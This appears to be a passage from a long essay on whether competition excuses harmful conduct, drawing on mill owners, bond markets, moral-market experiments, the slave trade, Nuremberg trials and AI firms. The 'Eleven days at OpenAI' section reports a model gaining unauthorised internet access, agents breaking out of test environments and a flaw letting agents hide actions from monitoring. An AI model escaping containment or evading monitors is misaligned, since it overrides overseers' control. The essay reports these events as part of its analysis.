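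Senior's argument about foreign rivals was better. British mills sold three-quarters of their output abroad, he wrote, while mills in other countries usually ran for thirteen hours or more. If British prices rose, foreign mills would win customers and expand, which would lower their costs, and Britain would never get the market back. He cited leading spinners of fine yarn who estimated that shorter hours would raise prices by 16 per cent. That is close to the 15 per cent that results from assuming a ten-hour day cuts sales but no costs. In the corrected column, a price rise of about 3 per cent would restore the old profit. Spinners of fine yarn probably needed more than that, since they spent less on cotton and more on labour.

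Some pottery owners in Marx's footnote asked for a law that would bind every owner. Senior's calculation also ruled out that remedy, because if all the profit comes from the last hour, a law shortening the day in every mill ruins every owner at once. Senior's version of the plea was therefore stronger than Marx's account of competition could support, and the mistake was in that stronger version.

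### After the Ten Hours Act

Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847, during a slump in which many mills were already working short time. It limited women, and young people between thirteen and eighteen, to ten hours a day, and few mills could run without them. Some owners got round the law by employing them in relays, which kept the machines running longer and made it hard for inspectors to tell who had worked when. In 1850 a new law fixed the hours between which they could work and in exchange allowed slightly longer weekdays, making a week of sixty hours, or an average of ten a day. According to Senior, an owner whose mill ran for only those hours would have no money to renew his machines.

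The industry grew instead. Senior had estimated that British mills used 280 million pounds of cotton a year. They used about 600 million in the mid-1840s and more than 1,000 million in 1860. A factory inspector quoted by Marx said that if Senior had been right, every cotton mill in the country would have been running at a loss since 1850.

We cannot know how the mills would have done in the 1850s without the Act. Railways, free trade and new markets all helped them, and they might have grown faster still with longer hours. Owners also ran their machines faster and gave each worker more of them to mind, so harder work made up for part of the shorter day. But this was room for manoeuvre that Senior's calculation had left out. Even before the Act, in 1844, Robert Gardner cut the day at his two large mills in Preston from twelve hours to eleven, and after about a year he was getting the same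 output at the same cost. Senior had forecast ruin, so the mills' growth refutes him even if the Act slowed it.

An owner who opposed the ten-hour day in 1837 still had a decent excuse for believing the forecast, because Senior, an Oxford professor, had endorsed it. Senior reported that Leonard Horner, the government's inspector for the district, agreed that ten hours would have "the most fatal consequences" and that workers would suffer first. Horner thought owners were making more than they said, perhaps 15 per cent, but Senior put this down to a misunderstanding about interest. Senior got his figures from the owners themselves, and he admitted that scarcely any of them knew his neighbour's profits or could state his own accurately.

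The excuse got weaker with time. Gardner's experiment and The Spectator's article both date from 1844, and anyone could check the arithmetic. When James Wilson, the founder of *The Economist*, used the last-hour argument against the ten-hour law in April 1848, opponents had been publicly challenging it for years. By then, an owner who repeated it needed a better reason than a professor's authority.

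Senior also tried to justify the long day, in case the excuse failed. He wrote that, except for the mule spinners, the workers mostly watched machines and joined broken threads, and that he had seen girls stand with folded arms the whole time he was in the room. If the work had been that light, the owners would have had little to excuse. But a girl who rests during a visit may still be exhausted after eleven and a half hours. Senior seems to have partly recognized this, since he did not think eleven-year-olds should work such a day, however light the task.

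### What lenders leave to governments

Ministers depend on lenders as mill owners depend on customers, and they often say that the lenders leave them no choice. Poulantzas thought that the state had some latitude but did not measure it. The American political scientist Layna Mosley tried to measure how much latitude governments had under one source of pressure, the investors who buy their bonds. For *Room to Move* (2000), she interviewed people who worked in the markets and analysed what determined the interest rates that rich democracies paid. She found that investors put strong pressure on these governments, but only over a narrow range of policy. They watched inflation and the size of the deficit, and cared much less about how a government divided its spending between, say, pensions and the army.

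Suppose investors demand a higher interest rate because a government's deficit has reached 6 per cent of national income, and the finance minister decides to bring it down to 3. She can cut pensions, cut military spending or raise a tax. If Mosley is right, investors have more or less imposed the 3 per cent target, but the minister has chosen who bears the cost. If she cuts pensions and says the markets made her do it, she is using real pressure to reduce the deficit as an excuse for her own choice of how to reduce it.

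Britain's experience in 2022 fits this account. Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the interest rate on its debt jumped within days. The pressure over borrowing was overwhelming, and within a month the government had withdrawn most of the cuts.

Governments in a weaker position have less room. After 2010 Greece could not borrow from private investors at a bearable rate, and the European governments and the International Monetary Fund that lent to it instead set detailed conditions on pensions, wages and the sale of state property. Investors also have more influence in poor countries. E-International Relations' *Class Matters* quotes Mosley's later book on this point and explains that these countries are short of capital and find it harder to borrow. This supports the poor governments in Young's account that said they could not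 afford to enforce labour law, although a government short of money can still choose which laws to enforce first.

Some politicians have claimed to be more constrained than they were. After Britain's Labour Party won the 1997 election, following four defeats in a row, its leaders explained much of their economic policy by globalisation. Watson and Hay, in *The discourse of globalisation and the logic of no alternative* (2003), find three separate accounts of what the world economy required, which the leaders combined flexibly even though the accounts could contradict one another. Such accounts might conflict if, for example, one held that companies go wherever taxes are lowest, so a government has to cut taxes, and another that they go wherever workers are best trained, so it has to pay for schools. Watson and Hay conclude that Labour presented globalisation as a fixed outside constraint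 to make its choices look necessary when it had alternatives, and that it did so to win elections.

The use of incompatible arguments for the same policies suggests that the policies were chosen before the arguments. This is not proof, because one of the arguments could have been right, and a party that had lost four elections may have sincerely believed that it had little choice. Politicians in France, Germany and Italy also appealed to globalisation or European integration, often strategically. If ministers repeat such appeals for long enough, their officials may stop considering alternatives, and the constraint then comes partly from habit.

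People who make these appeals usually don't say where the constraint came from. Money could leave Britain easily in 1997 partly because a British government had abolished its controls on sending capital abroad in 1979. Calling capital flows a fact of nature after that ignores that they were partly a result of policy. Some governments have even tied their own hands on purpose, which raises further questions about the plea. Still, a minister in 1997 had not abolished the controls, and restoring them without other countries would have been costly. Watson and Hay call the crude thesis of a single world market convincingly discredited, but a milder version had some merit, because nearly all rich countries cut their tax rates on company profits in the decades after 1980, and each could point to the others.

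### Forty-five experiments on competition

Mill owners and ministers claim that competition left them no workable alternative. People also make a looser claim, that competition wears down participants' morals, so that a decent person in a ruthless trade ends up behaving ruthlessly. If that were so, the plea might excuse people who were never close to ruin.

In an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, participants were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Later studies with other designs gave conflicting results. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle the matter by having many teams test the same question at once. They randomly selected 50 of the 95 teams that had submitted designs, and 45 of the 50 delivered a working experiment. Each team had to compare people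 who competed with people who did not, but could decide for itself what counted as competing and as moral behaviour. In January 2022 the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people, recruited online, to the designs.

In one experiment, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning ten pence for each correct answer they claimed. Those in the competing group earned another seventy pence if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival, so lying could help them win. In another, the fastest of 25 people at a dull slider task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of fifty pence to give to charity. In a third, participants competed only for symbolic medals, then could add to or reduce one another's money at a small cost to themselves.

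On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 of a standard deviation, less than half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor will have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Huber and colleagues found no clear effect when they looked only at the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

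Results varied across designs much more than chance would explain. Four designs showed a clear harmful effect and one a clear beneficial effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies from design to design by about 0.17 of a standard deviation, twice the size of the average effect. Under their statistical model, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. So "competition corrupts" is too general to excuse anyone, because the effect depends a great deal on what people are competing for and how. The organisers looked for features that might explain the variation, such as whether misbehaving helped people win. They found little, but they had too few designs to detect much.

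Participants in the study competed online with strangers for small sums, so none of them risked losing a business or a job. They had plenty of room to choose, and on average they behaved almost the same as people who were not competing. The results therefore count against the looser claim about morals, but they do not test the original plea that refraining would cost too much.

The experiments also leave out selection. Suppose 10 of the 100 equally sized firms in a trade cheat, and cheating makes a firm grow by 10 per cent a year while honest firms stay the same size. The cheats will have 22 per cent of the trade after ten years and 43 per cent after twenty, although no one's morals have changed. A market can therefore become much dirtier than the experiments suggest. But this is a weaker excuse for an individual executive than it might seem, because the honest firms in the example lose market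 share but stay in business, and the cheats were cheating before anyone put pressure on them.

### Eleven days at OpenAI

AI companies provide one recent test of the claim that nobody leading a race can stop. OpenAI had already paused some training before Amodei's essay of September 2026. Later that month, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data.

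The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that security flaws let agents move between systems and reach the live internet. The company repaired the flaws it had found, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October.

One of the leading companies did stop, without waiting for a law or an agreement to bind its rivals. That refutes the broadest form of the plea, which hardly anyone defends when pressed. The more useful question is how long such a company can stop. Eleven days is not very long, only about 3 per cent of a year, whereas cutting the working day from eleven and a half hours to ten took 13 per cent off a mill's running time every year.

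The pause lasted eleven days, roughly a tenth of the four months or so that DeepSeek needed to match OpenAI's o1. But the gap to a Chinese follower in 2024 is a poor guide to the gap between American companies in 2026. If a rival was only two weeks behind, the pause used up most of OpenAI's lead. Even then, OpenAI would have lost only its lead, since a company can be second for a month and still have customers, researchers and money.

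The pause is also weak evidence because it followed an incident, which gave OpenAI strong reasons to stop whatever its rivals did. Since its agents' attack in July, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it could hardly go on training while it knew of a gap in its safeguards. Similarly, a mill owner who stops a machine for repair after it crushes someone's hand has not shown that he can afford a shorter working day.

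It is also unclear why the pause ended when it did. The repairs may have taken eleven days, in which case we cannot infer from the episode how much longer OpenAI could have waited. Competition may also have hurried the restart. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI also says that its testing found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used while hiding from its monitors. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the company restarted too soon.

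Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause was that a longer stop would make it lose its ability to do safety research. To test this, a company near the front would have to pause for several months and see whether it could still hire good people and raise money. Until then the claim is a forecast by an interested party, as Senior's was. It may be a better forecast than Senior's, because a few months can matter more in AI than they did in cotton.

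Smaller companies have much less room. Suppose a start-up has $6 million in the bank and spends $1 million a month while it builds its first product. A two-month delay for safety tests uses up a third of its money, and investors may not replace it. A company with several products and rich backers can delay one product by two months and still pay its staff. The start-up is like Young's garment makers on the edge of insolvency, and its plea deserves more sympathy. There may also be less reason to ask it to stop if its models are far behind the best ones.

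A big company can have less room to choose than its size suggests. The leading AI companies, for example, spend enormous sums on chips and rely on investors who expect quick results. An executive who makes this argument could support it by publishing how many months of delay the company could survive and what it would have to give up. Senior's informants in Manchester gave him only estimates of their own profits, and he based his argument on those.

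## Whether it matters that someone else would do it

Even a company that could survive a long delay may argue that delaying would achieve little, because if a rival would build the same system a month later, the world gets the system anyway. Steinbeck's tractor driver said much the same about knocking down the tenant's house. On the replaceability argument, the act is therefore not wrong. An actor with plenty of money and time can use this argument as easily as one close to bankruptcy.

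In October 2016 some British MPs wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that other Western countries would rapidly fill the space and supply arms "with nothing like the same compunctions". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as an example of the argument that someone else would do it. Johnson made two claims, that somebody would replace Britain and that the replacement would be worse. If only the first is true, selling is no worse than refusing, and if both are true, selling is better.

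The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined such claims in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He thought that most of us are unlikely to take the argument very seriously in cases like these, but that it is very hard to dispute, especially for someone who judges acts mainly by their consequences. He also distinguished it from other arguments that one person's act is insignificant, such as the argument that its effect is too small to notice.

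In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later, the bandits feel guilty and change their method. Each lunch is a plate of a hundred baked beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, but no single bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover argues that harm can be divided, so a bandit who does a hundredth of a noticeable harm to each of a hundred people has done as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch.

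That answer works when each person does only a small harm, but not when someone else would do the same harm in their place. If one bandit leaves a bean alone, it stays on the plate unless another bandit is waiting to take it.

### How much difference refusing makes

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, had described a clear case of replacement in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job strains the family because they have small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the post will otherwise go to someone with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with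 more zeal.

A simple formula gives the difference that refusing would make:

Harm avoided by refusing = H − p × R

H is the harm done if I act, p is the chance that somebody replaces me, and R is the harm my replacement would do. Suppose George's research would do 4 units of harm and the keener chemist's would do 10.

| Chance that the keener chemist takes the post | Harm if George accepts | Expected harm if he refuses | Harm avoided by refusing |
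| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 per cent | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| 40 per cent | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With these figures, refusing does more harm than good whenever the chance of replacement is above 40 per cent. But this holds only if George remains less zealous than the other chemist. If he settles in and works just as hard, H rises to 10 and accepting the job achieves nothing. He may also lose the post if his employers notice how slowly he works.

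People who say "someone else will do it" usually mean that their replacement would do about as much harm, not more. If so, refusing avoids some harm on average unless replacement is certain. If an arms shipment would kill 1,000 people, and another seller is 95 per cent likely to send the same shipment, refusing still saves 50 lives on average. A replacement may also need time. If a rival seller takes six months to deliver, people might escape the war zone or the war might end in the meantime.

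Williams accepted, for the sake of argument, that the outcome would be worse if George refused the job. He thought that anyone who judges only by consequences must therefore tell George to take it, and that this is the wrong answer. On their view, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams rejected that view because each of us is specially responsible for our own acts, and because George's opposition to these weapons is part of what makes his life his own. He did not treat this as an absolute rule. In a companion example, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a traveller named Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

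Glover had less sympathy for refusals like George's. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture includes the line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover suspected that someone who lives by this line is too possessive about his own virtue.

If George takes the post, the formula might justify his decision, but it would not excuse it. An excuse would come from his poverty, his health and his children, and a well-paid executive does not have that excuse.

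### If it excuses one, it excuses all

Falk and colleagues describe a citizen who wants a permit he is not entitled to. He needs to find only one official who will take a bribe. Suppose there are ten officials, and each has a 30 per cent chance of accepting. If the first official he asks refuses, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of her nine colleagues will accept. So she can say "someone else will" with great confidence, even though most of her colleagues are honest.

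If she takes the bribe for that reason, and her colleagues reason the same way, all ten become corrupt, and each can be certain that refusing would change nothing. Anyone who accepts this excuse from one official has to accept it from the other nine, because all of them are right about the facts. The citizen then gets his illegal permit, and no official is to blame.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people in this position ask the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference by itself, as with the two fires that destroyed Tony's house, but the man would have lived if neither gunman had fired. Parfit concludes that even an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.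 He reaches the same conclusion about a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that makes every victim's pain worse by an amount too small to feel.

Parfit's principle fits companies that are all building dangerous systems at once better than it fits one person with many possible replacements. If one official takes a bribe that nine others would have taken, only one has acted, so there is no set of acts to condemn.

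That case has a simpler answer. Someone who pockets a wallet left on a train has to give it back because he has it, even if the next passenger would have taken it and leaving it would not have helped the owner. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer of Enron, went to prison for his part in concealing huge losses at the American energy company, which collapsed in 2001. Falk and colleagues quote his later remark that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it". *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), notes for a Pomona College course, mentions a further objection, that people who care about fairness think it wrong to be unfair whether or not it adds to anyone's burden. An official who takes the bribe profits from her colleagues' honesty, even if taking it changes nothing for the public.

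A defender of the argument can reply that none of this shows what good the official would do by refusing. That is true, and if nothing could change her colleagues' conduct, she might do none. But their conduct depends partly on whether people accept the excuse that someone else would take the bribe, and accepting it helps to make it true. Suppose the government prosecutes whoever takes a bribe, regardless of who else would have done so, and the chance that any one official accepts falls from 30 per cent to 2. The chance that at least one of nine colleagues would accept then falls from 96 per cent to about 17.

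According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the notes for a later year of the same course, Glover also discussed the worry that people who believed such arguments would use bad versions of them to rationalise terrible behaviour. One response is to keep the idea "esoteric", known only to a few people who can handle it. That does little to solve the problem when the few are ministers and executives, who have the most to rationalise.

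### What Pitt told the Commons

British defenders of the slave trade made the argument on a national scale. If Britain gave up the trade, they said, France, Portugal and other nations would take it over, so Africans would gain nothing and Britain would lose its ships and profits. Some added that foreign captains would treat their captives worse, since a 1788 act of Parliament had limited the number of people a British ship could carry.

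Suppose that British ships carried about 40,000 people a year and that, after abolition, three-quarters of that trade would have moved to foreign ships. By the formula, abolition would have spared 10,000 people a year from enslavement. Now suppose that one captive in ten died on British ships and one in six on foreign ones. Deaths at sea would have risen from 4,000 to 5,000 a year. A defender of the trade who counted only those deaths could have called abolition inhumane, although it would have kept 10,000 people out of slavery. The result depends on what counts as harm, and the person making the plea usually decides that.

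The prime minister, William Pitt, answered the defenders of the slave trade in the House of Commons in the debate that began on 2 April 1792. He asked how the trade could ever end if every nation waited for all the others to agree. Britain was more deeply involved than any other nation, he argued, so the others had much better reason to use Britain as an excuse than Britain had to use them. If Britain refused to stop, then by the defenders' own reasoning it would have to answer for other nations' crimes as well as its own.

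His point about example had evidence behind it. That March the Danish government had decided to ban its subjects from the trade starting in 1803, so one small nation was already willing to go first.

The Commons voted by 230 to 85 to abolish the slave trade "gradually", the House of Lords delayed even that, and Parliament did not ban it until 1807. The results gave some support to both sides. Slavers from other countries, mostly Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish, carried roughly three million more Africans across the Atlantic, and the trade to Brazil and Cuba grew. But they fell far short of replacing the British trade, partly because Parliament also banned imports into Britain's own colonies, so no foreign captain could lawfully supply them. The trade's defenders had treated Britain as one shipper among many, but it also governed several of the largest markets.

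### Eight people and eight mice

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people behave worse when they think somebody else would do the same thing anyway. In 2013 Falk and Szech ran an experiment with mice and markets that came close to testing this. They offered 124 people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. If a participant took the money, the experimenters gassed the mouse. Laboratories had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed them all, as participants learned afterwards. Of those who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money.

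In a second version, a seller and a buyer had ten rounds to agree on how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In at least one round, 72.2 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less. With nine sellers and seven buyers in one market, 76 per cent did, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*. Falk said in a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), that the thought "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will" was a general characteristic of markets.

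But a seller who faces a single buyer cannot say this, because the mouse lives if she refuses. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, also noticed that the people who decided alone had decided once, while the traders had ten chances to give in. They ran a similar experiment in Zurich, with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's operation in place of the mouse. They separately varied whether people traded in a market and how many rounds they played. The table shows the share of participants willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

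| | Deciding outside a market | Trading in a market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One round | 41.2 per cent | 41.8 per cent |
| Ten rounds | 69.4 per cent | 74.5 per cent |

The extra rounds made a significant difference, but the market did not. If the same is true of Falk and Szech's experiment in Bonn, their result for pairs of traders shows little about the effects of competition or replacement.

Falk, Neuber and Szech tested directly whether people are more willing to do harm when someone else may do it anyway. They put 128 people into groups of eight, and each group decided about eight mice. Everyone chose once, at the same time, whether to take €10, and if even one member took it, all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6 per cent took the money, compared with 46.0 per cent of people who decided alone about one mouse. (The two papers probably share that comparison group, since both report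 124 people and the same percentage.) The rise is moderate and only just statistically significant, but at least one person in every group took the money, so all the mice died.

They repeated the experiment with a children's cancer charity instead of mice. When deciding alone, 39.7 per cent of participants kept €10 and gave up a €15 donation. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation, 58.3 per cent kept the money. When group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices, 72.1 per cent kept it, and once somebody had cancelled the donation, almost everyone who followed took the €10.

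The participants underestimated how replaceable they were. Judging by actual choices in the charity groups, the chance that all seven others would donate was about 0.2 per cent, and nearly everyone overestimated it. Outsiders who were paid for accurate guesses overestimated it to about the same degree, so the participants were not bending the facts to suit themselves. Their excuse was even truer than they thought, which is a good reason not to assume that its truth settles the matter. Falk and colleagues estimate that the average member of a mouse group valued the eight mice at about €71, though the figure rests on several modelling assumptions and a minority who cared a great deal raises it. Together the participants brought about an outcome that most of them thought worse than going without €10.

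About 18 per cent of the people who were sure they could not save the mice still refused the money, as George might have done.

In Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), participants traded for small profits, and each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, each trader could trade only one unit, so holding back usually reduced the total number of trades. In another, any trader could supply the entire market, so holding back did not reduce the total. Trades with tiny gains and comparatively large harm attracted 16 per cent of participants in the first market and 83 per cent in the second. The effect was just as strong when the experimenters grouped people with similar moral views, so a few unscrupulous traders do not explain it.

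Participants in both markets rated such trades about equally inappropriate, so the excuse changed what people did without persuading them that it was right.

A clear rule may protect people from the temptation to excuse an act because someone else would do it. Bartling's early account of his experiments, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (2015), said that participants ignored the possibility of replacement when they all understood an act to be wrong, but accepted that excuse when they had no shared view. The later working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), again reported a clear pattern. The published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023), claims only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. The vaccine experiment counts against a stronger claim, since most of its participants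 thought the selfish choice inappropriate and most of them still traded when they were replaceable. Norms probably help, but less in a market where people can see that their own restraint achieves nothing.

This matters for AI because it has few settled norms. Most people agree that gassing a mouse for €10 needs a defence, but there is no similar agreement about releasing a powerful model after three months of testing instead of six. Bartling expected people to use the argument that someone else would do it when such agreement is missing.

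### Whether careful firms should lead

Altman argued in 2015, and Anthropic's founders argued later, that a careful developer should be at the front because otherwise a less careful one would be. Like the older chemist, they claim that the replacement would be worse. But George keeps the keener chemist out by taking a post that already exists, whereas founding an AI company creates a new post and leaves the existing rivals in place.

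The formula therefore has to include what rivals would do both if the firm builds and if it stays out. Suppose a careful firm's system would do 5 units of harm and a reckless rival's would do 20. There is a 90 per cent chance that the rival will build its system, so the expected harm if the careful firm stays out is 18.

| What the rival does if the careful firm enters | Harm if the careful firm enters | Harm if it stays out | Harm avoided by staying out |
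| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up | 5 | 18 | −13 |
| Carries on as before | 5 + 18 = 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Hurries, so that its harm rises to 25 | 5 + 22.5 = 27.5 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Copies safeguards, so that its harm falls to 10 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 18 | −4 |

People who make the argument usually have the first row in mind, but no leading company has given up because a careful one appeared. In the second and third rows, the careful firm makes matters worse, however careful it is. The argument therefore depends on the fourth row, where, with these figures, the firm must reduce its rival's harm by more than a quarter, from 20 to below about 14.4, to make up for its own.

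So it isn't enough for an executive to show that others would have built AI anyway, which is nearly certain by now. He also needs evidence of how his company affected its rivals, and there is some on each side. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public the following March. That looks like the third row, although Google had been developing similar systems for years.

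Anthropic can point to its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December and Google DeepMind published one the next May, which seems to fit the fourth row. But the British government had also asked the companies for safety policies before its summit that November, so Anthropic's example can't fully explain theirs. If companies do copy one another's policies, they may also copy Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause. Amodei's account of how rivals responded when recruits turned them down is useful evidence, but it comes from the person whose strategy it supports. Rivals could easily confirm or deny it.

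The claim also needs evidence that the careful firm is more careful than the rest and will stay so. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought they could be safer still. If every company enters because it trusts itself more than the others, most of them must be wrong about being the safest. A firm's opinion of its own care is therefore weak evidence. Evaluators with the same access to several companies could compare how long each one tests a model, how often it overrides its own safety staff, and what it does when a rival is about to release something first.

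## Whether those who plead compulsion try to end it

A company or government that says its rivals force it to do something it regrets should welcome a rule that restrains all of them at once. If it opposes such a rule, people have reason to doubt its plea, just as they would doubt a shopkeeper who said he was emptying the till at gunpoint but waved the police away. Its response is often easier to check than what a rival would have done in its place, because petitions, lobbying and donations leave public records.

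### The potters of Staffordshire

The pottery owners in Marx's footnote did ask for such a rule. Marx reports that early in 1863 twenty-six firms with large Staffordshire potteries, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for "some legislative enactment". Government commissioners had heard from boys in the trade such as William Wood, aged nine, who had started work before he was eight and carried moulds from six in the morning until about nine at night. The owners deplored such evils but wrote that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" between manufacturers. In 1864 Parliament extended the factory laws to the potteries.

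The memorial supports the owners' plea because they asked for a limit on their own conduct. Its support is weaker for the years before 1863. A commission had described child labour in the potteries in 1843, and the law had limited children's hours in cotton mills since the 1830s, so an owner who pleaded competition in 1850 could have asked for a law then.

The owners were probably right about private agreements. In the same footnote, Marx describes cotton manufacturers in Blackburn who agreed to shorten their mills' hours for a fixed period when the price of cotton rose. By the time the agreement ended in late 1871, the richer firms, which both spun and wove, had used the cut in output to expand at the small firms' expense. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it. Their selfish motive doesn't weaken their plea, because they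 had to show only that they could not afford to shorten hours alone.

Some Lancashire mill owners instead campaigned to repeal the Ten Hours Act of 1847, even though it bound all of them, and had their workers sign petitions. One worker told a factory inspector that he had known he was putting his hand "to a wrong thing", but had signed because he would otherwise have lost his job. Owners also cut wages by more than the shorter day could explain. Some men who had earned ten shillings a week now earned seven and sixpence, and many of them said they would still rather work ten hours. An owner who had blamed his neighbours' competition for the long day could not easily explain why he wanted it back, though he could still point to competition from foreign mills, as Senior had.

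### What the judges at Nuremberg asked

During the Second World War, German companies forced foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates to work for them, and many died. In 1947 and 1948, American tribunals at Nuremberg tried leading industrialists, who said the Nazi state had left them no choice. Nothing that potters or AI companies have done is comparable, but the judgments are useful because the judges had to examine in detail how far people who ran large businesses had acted under compulsion.

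The Nazi state set production quotas and punished firms that missed them. When the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and five colleagues stood trial, the judges accepted the defence of necessity on the forced-labour charge for everyone except Flick and Bernhard Weiss. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger quota of freight cars than the government required and had helped obtain Russian prisoners to build them. The judges found that he did this to keep the plant near full capacity, not out of fear.

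In 1948, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that tried the directors of the chemical company I.G. Farben reviewed this judgment and a French one against the steelmaker Hermann Röchling and his colleagues. The table also includes the defendants from the arms firm Krupp, whose case the Americans decided at about the same time.

| Defendants | What the judges found | Result on the forced-labour charge |
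| --- | --- | --- |
| Steinbrinck, Burkart, Kaletsch and Terberger (Flick) | They acted under the state's pressure | Acquitted |
| Flick and Weiss | They sought a larger quota, and prisoners to fill it | Convicted |
| Hermann Röchling | He urged Berlin to draft young people from occupied countries | Convicted |
| Ernst Röchling and Maier | No proof that they took any initiative | Acquitted |
| Alfried Krupp and ten colleagues | The firm had an "ardent desire" for forced labour | Convicted |

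The Nuernberg Military Tribunal in the Farben case concluded from earlier cases that necessity is no defence for someone who was himself responsible for the order, went beyond what it required, or acted on his own initiative.

Krupp's lawyers argued that the armaments ministry had fixed the firm's quotas and that not enough other workers were available. In *United States v Krupp* (1948), the judges first asked what the defendants had honestly believed and wanted, whereas the Model Penal Code asks what a person of reasonable firmness would have done. The judges held that compulsion excuses someone only if it makes him do what he otherwise would not have done, so he has no such defence if his will "coincides with the will of those from whom the alleged compulsion emanates". They distinguished this case from that of the Flick defendants, who for the most part had not wanted forced labour.

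This seems right, though it oddly implies that if two directors face the same threat and sign the same order, only the one who dislikes signing has an excuse. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued similarly in 1969 that a person who does something for his own reasons is responsible for it even if a threat would have made him do it anyway, because the threat does not explain what he did. Reluctance is hard to prove, since anyone can claim it afterwards, so the judges looked at what the defendants had asked for at the time.

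The Nuernberg Military Tribunal also weighed the threat to the defendants against the harm they did. It thought the worst likely penalty for refusing slave labour was that Krupp would lose his plant and the others their posts. The defence's own evidence included the case of a general whom the High Command had dismissed for refusing to deport French workers. The tribunal added that even in a concentration camp the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they put in danger every day. It also found a "flat contradiction" in the defence, which claimed both that the men dared not disobey the state and that they had repeatedly defied the Gestapo to help their workers.

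One of the convicted directors, Ewald Loeser, had resigned from Krupp during the war over the firm's policies. The presiding judge was convinced that Loeser had belonged to the underground that tried to overthrow Hitler, and that he escaped execution only because the Allies arrived before his trial. The judge still voted to convict him, but wanted to sentence him only to the time he had already served. Loeser had done more to end the compulsion than anyone could reasonably ask, and in the judge's view this justified a lighter sentence but did not clear him of what the firm did while he helped to run it.

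The Farben rule carries over to competition fairly well. A firm that cuts its safety testing to match a rival's release date may be responding to pressure, but one that cuts testing when no rival is about to release anything has acted on its own initiative, like the first mover in Marx's example. A firm that campaigned against a law protecting testing time has helped maintain the pressure, as Sartre's settlers did.

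### When the rival drops out

Sometimes the pressure ends on its own, and people who gave it as their only reason must decide what to do next. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

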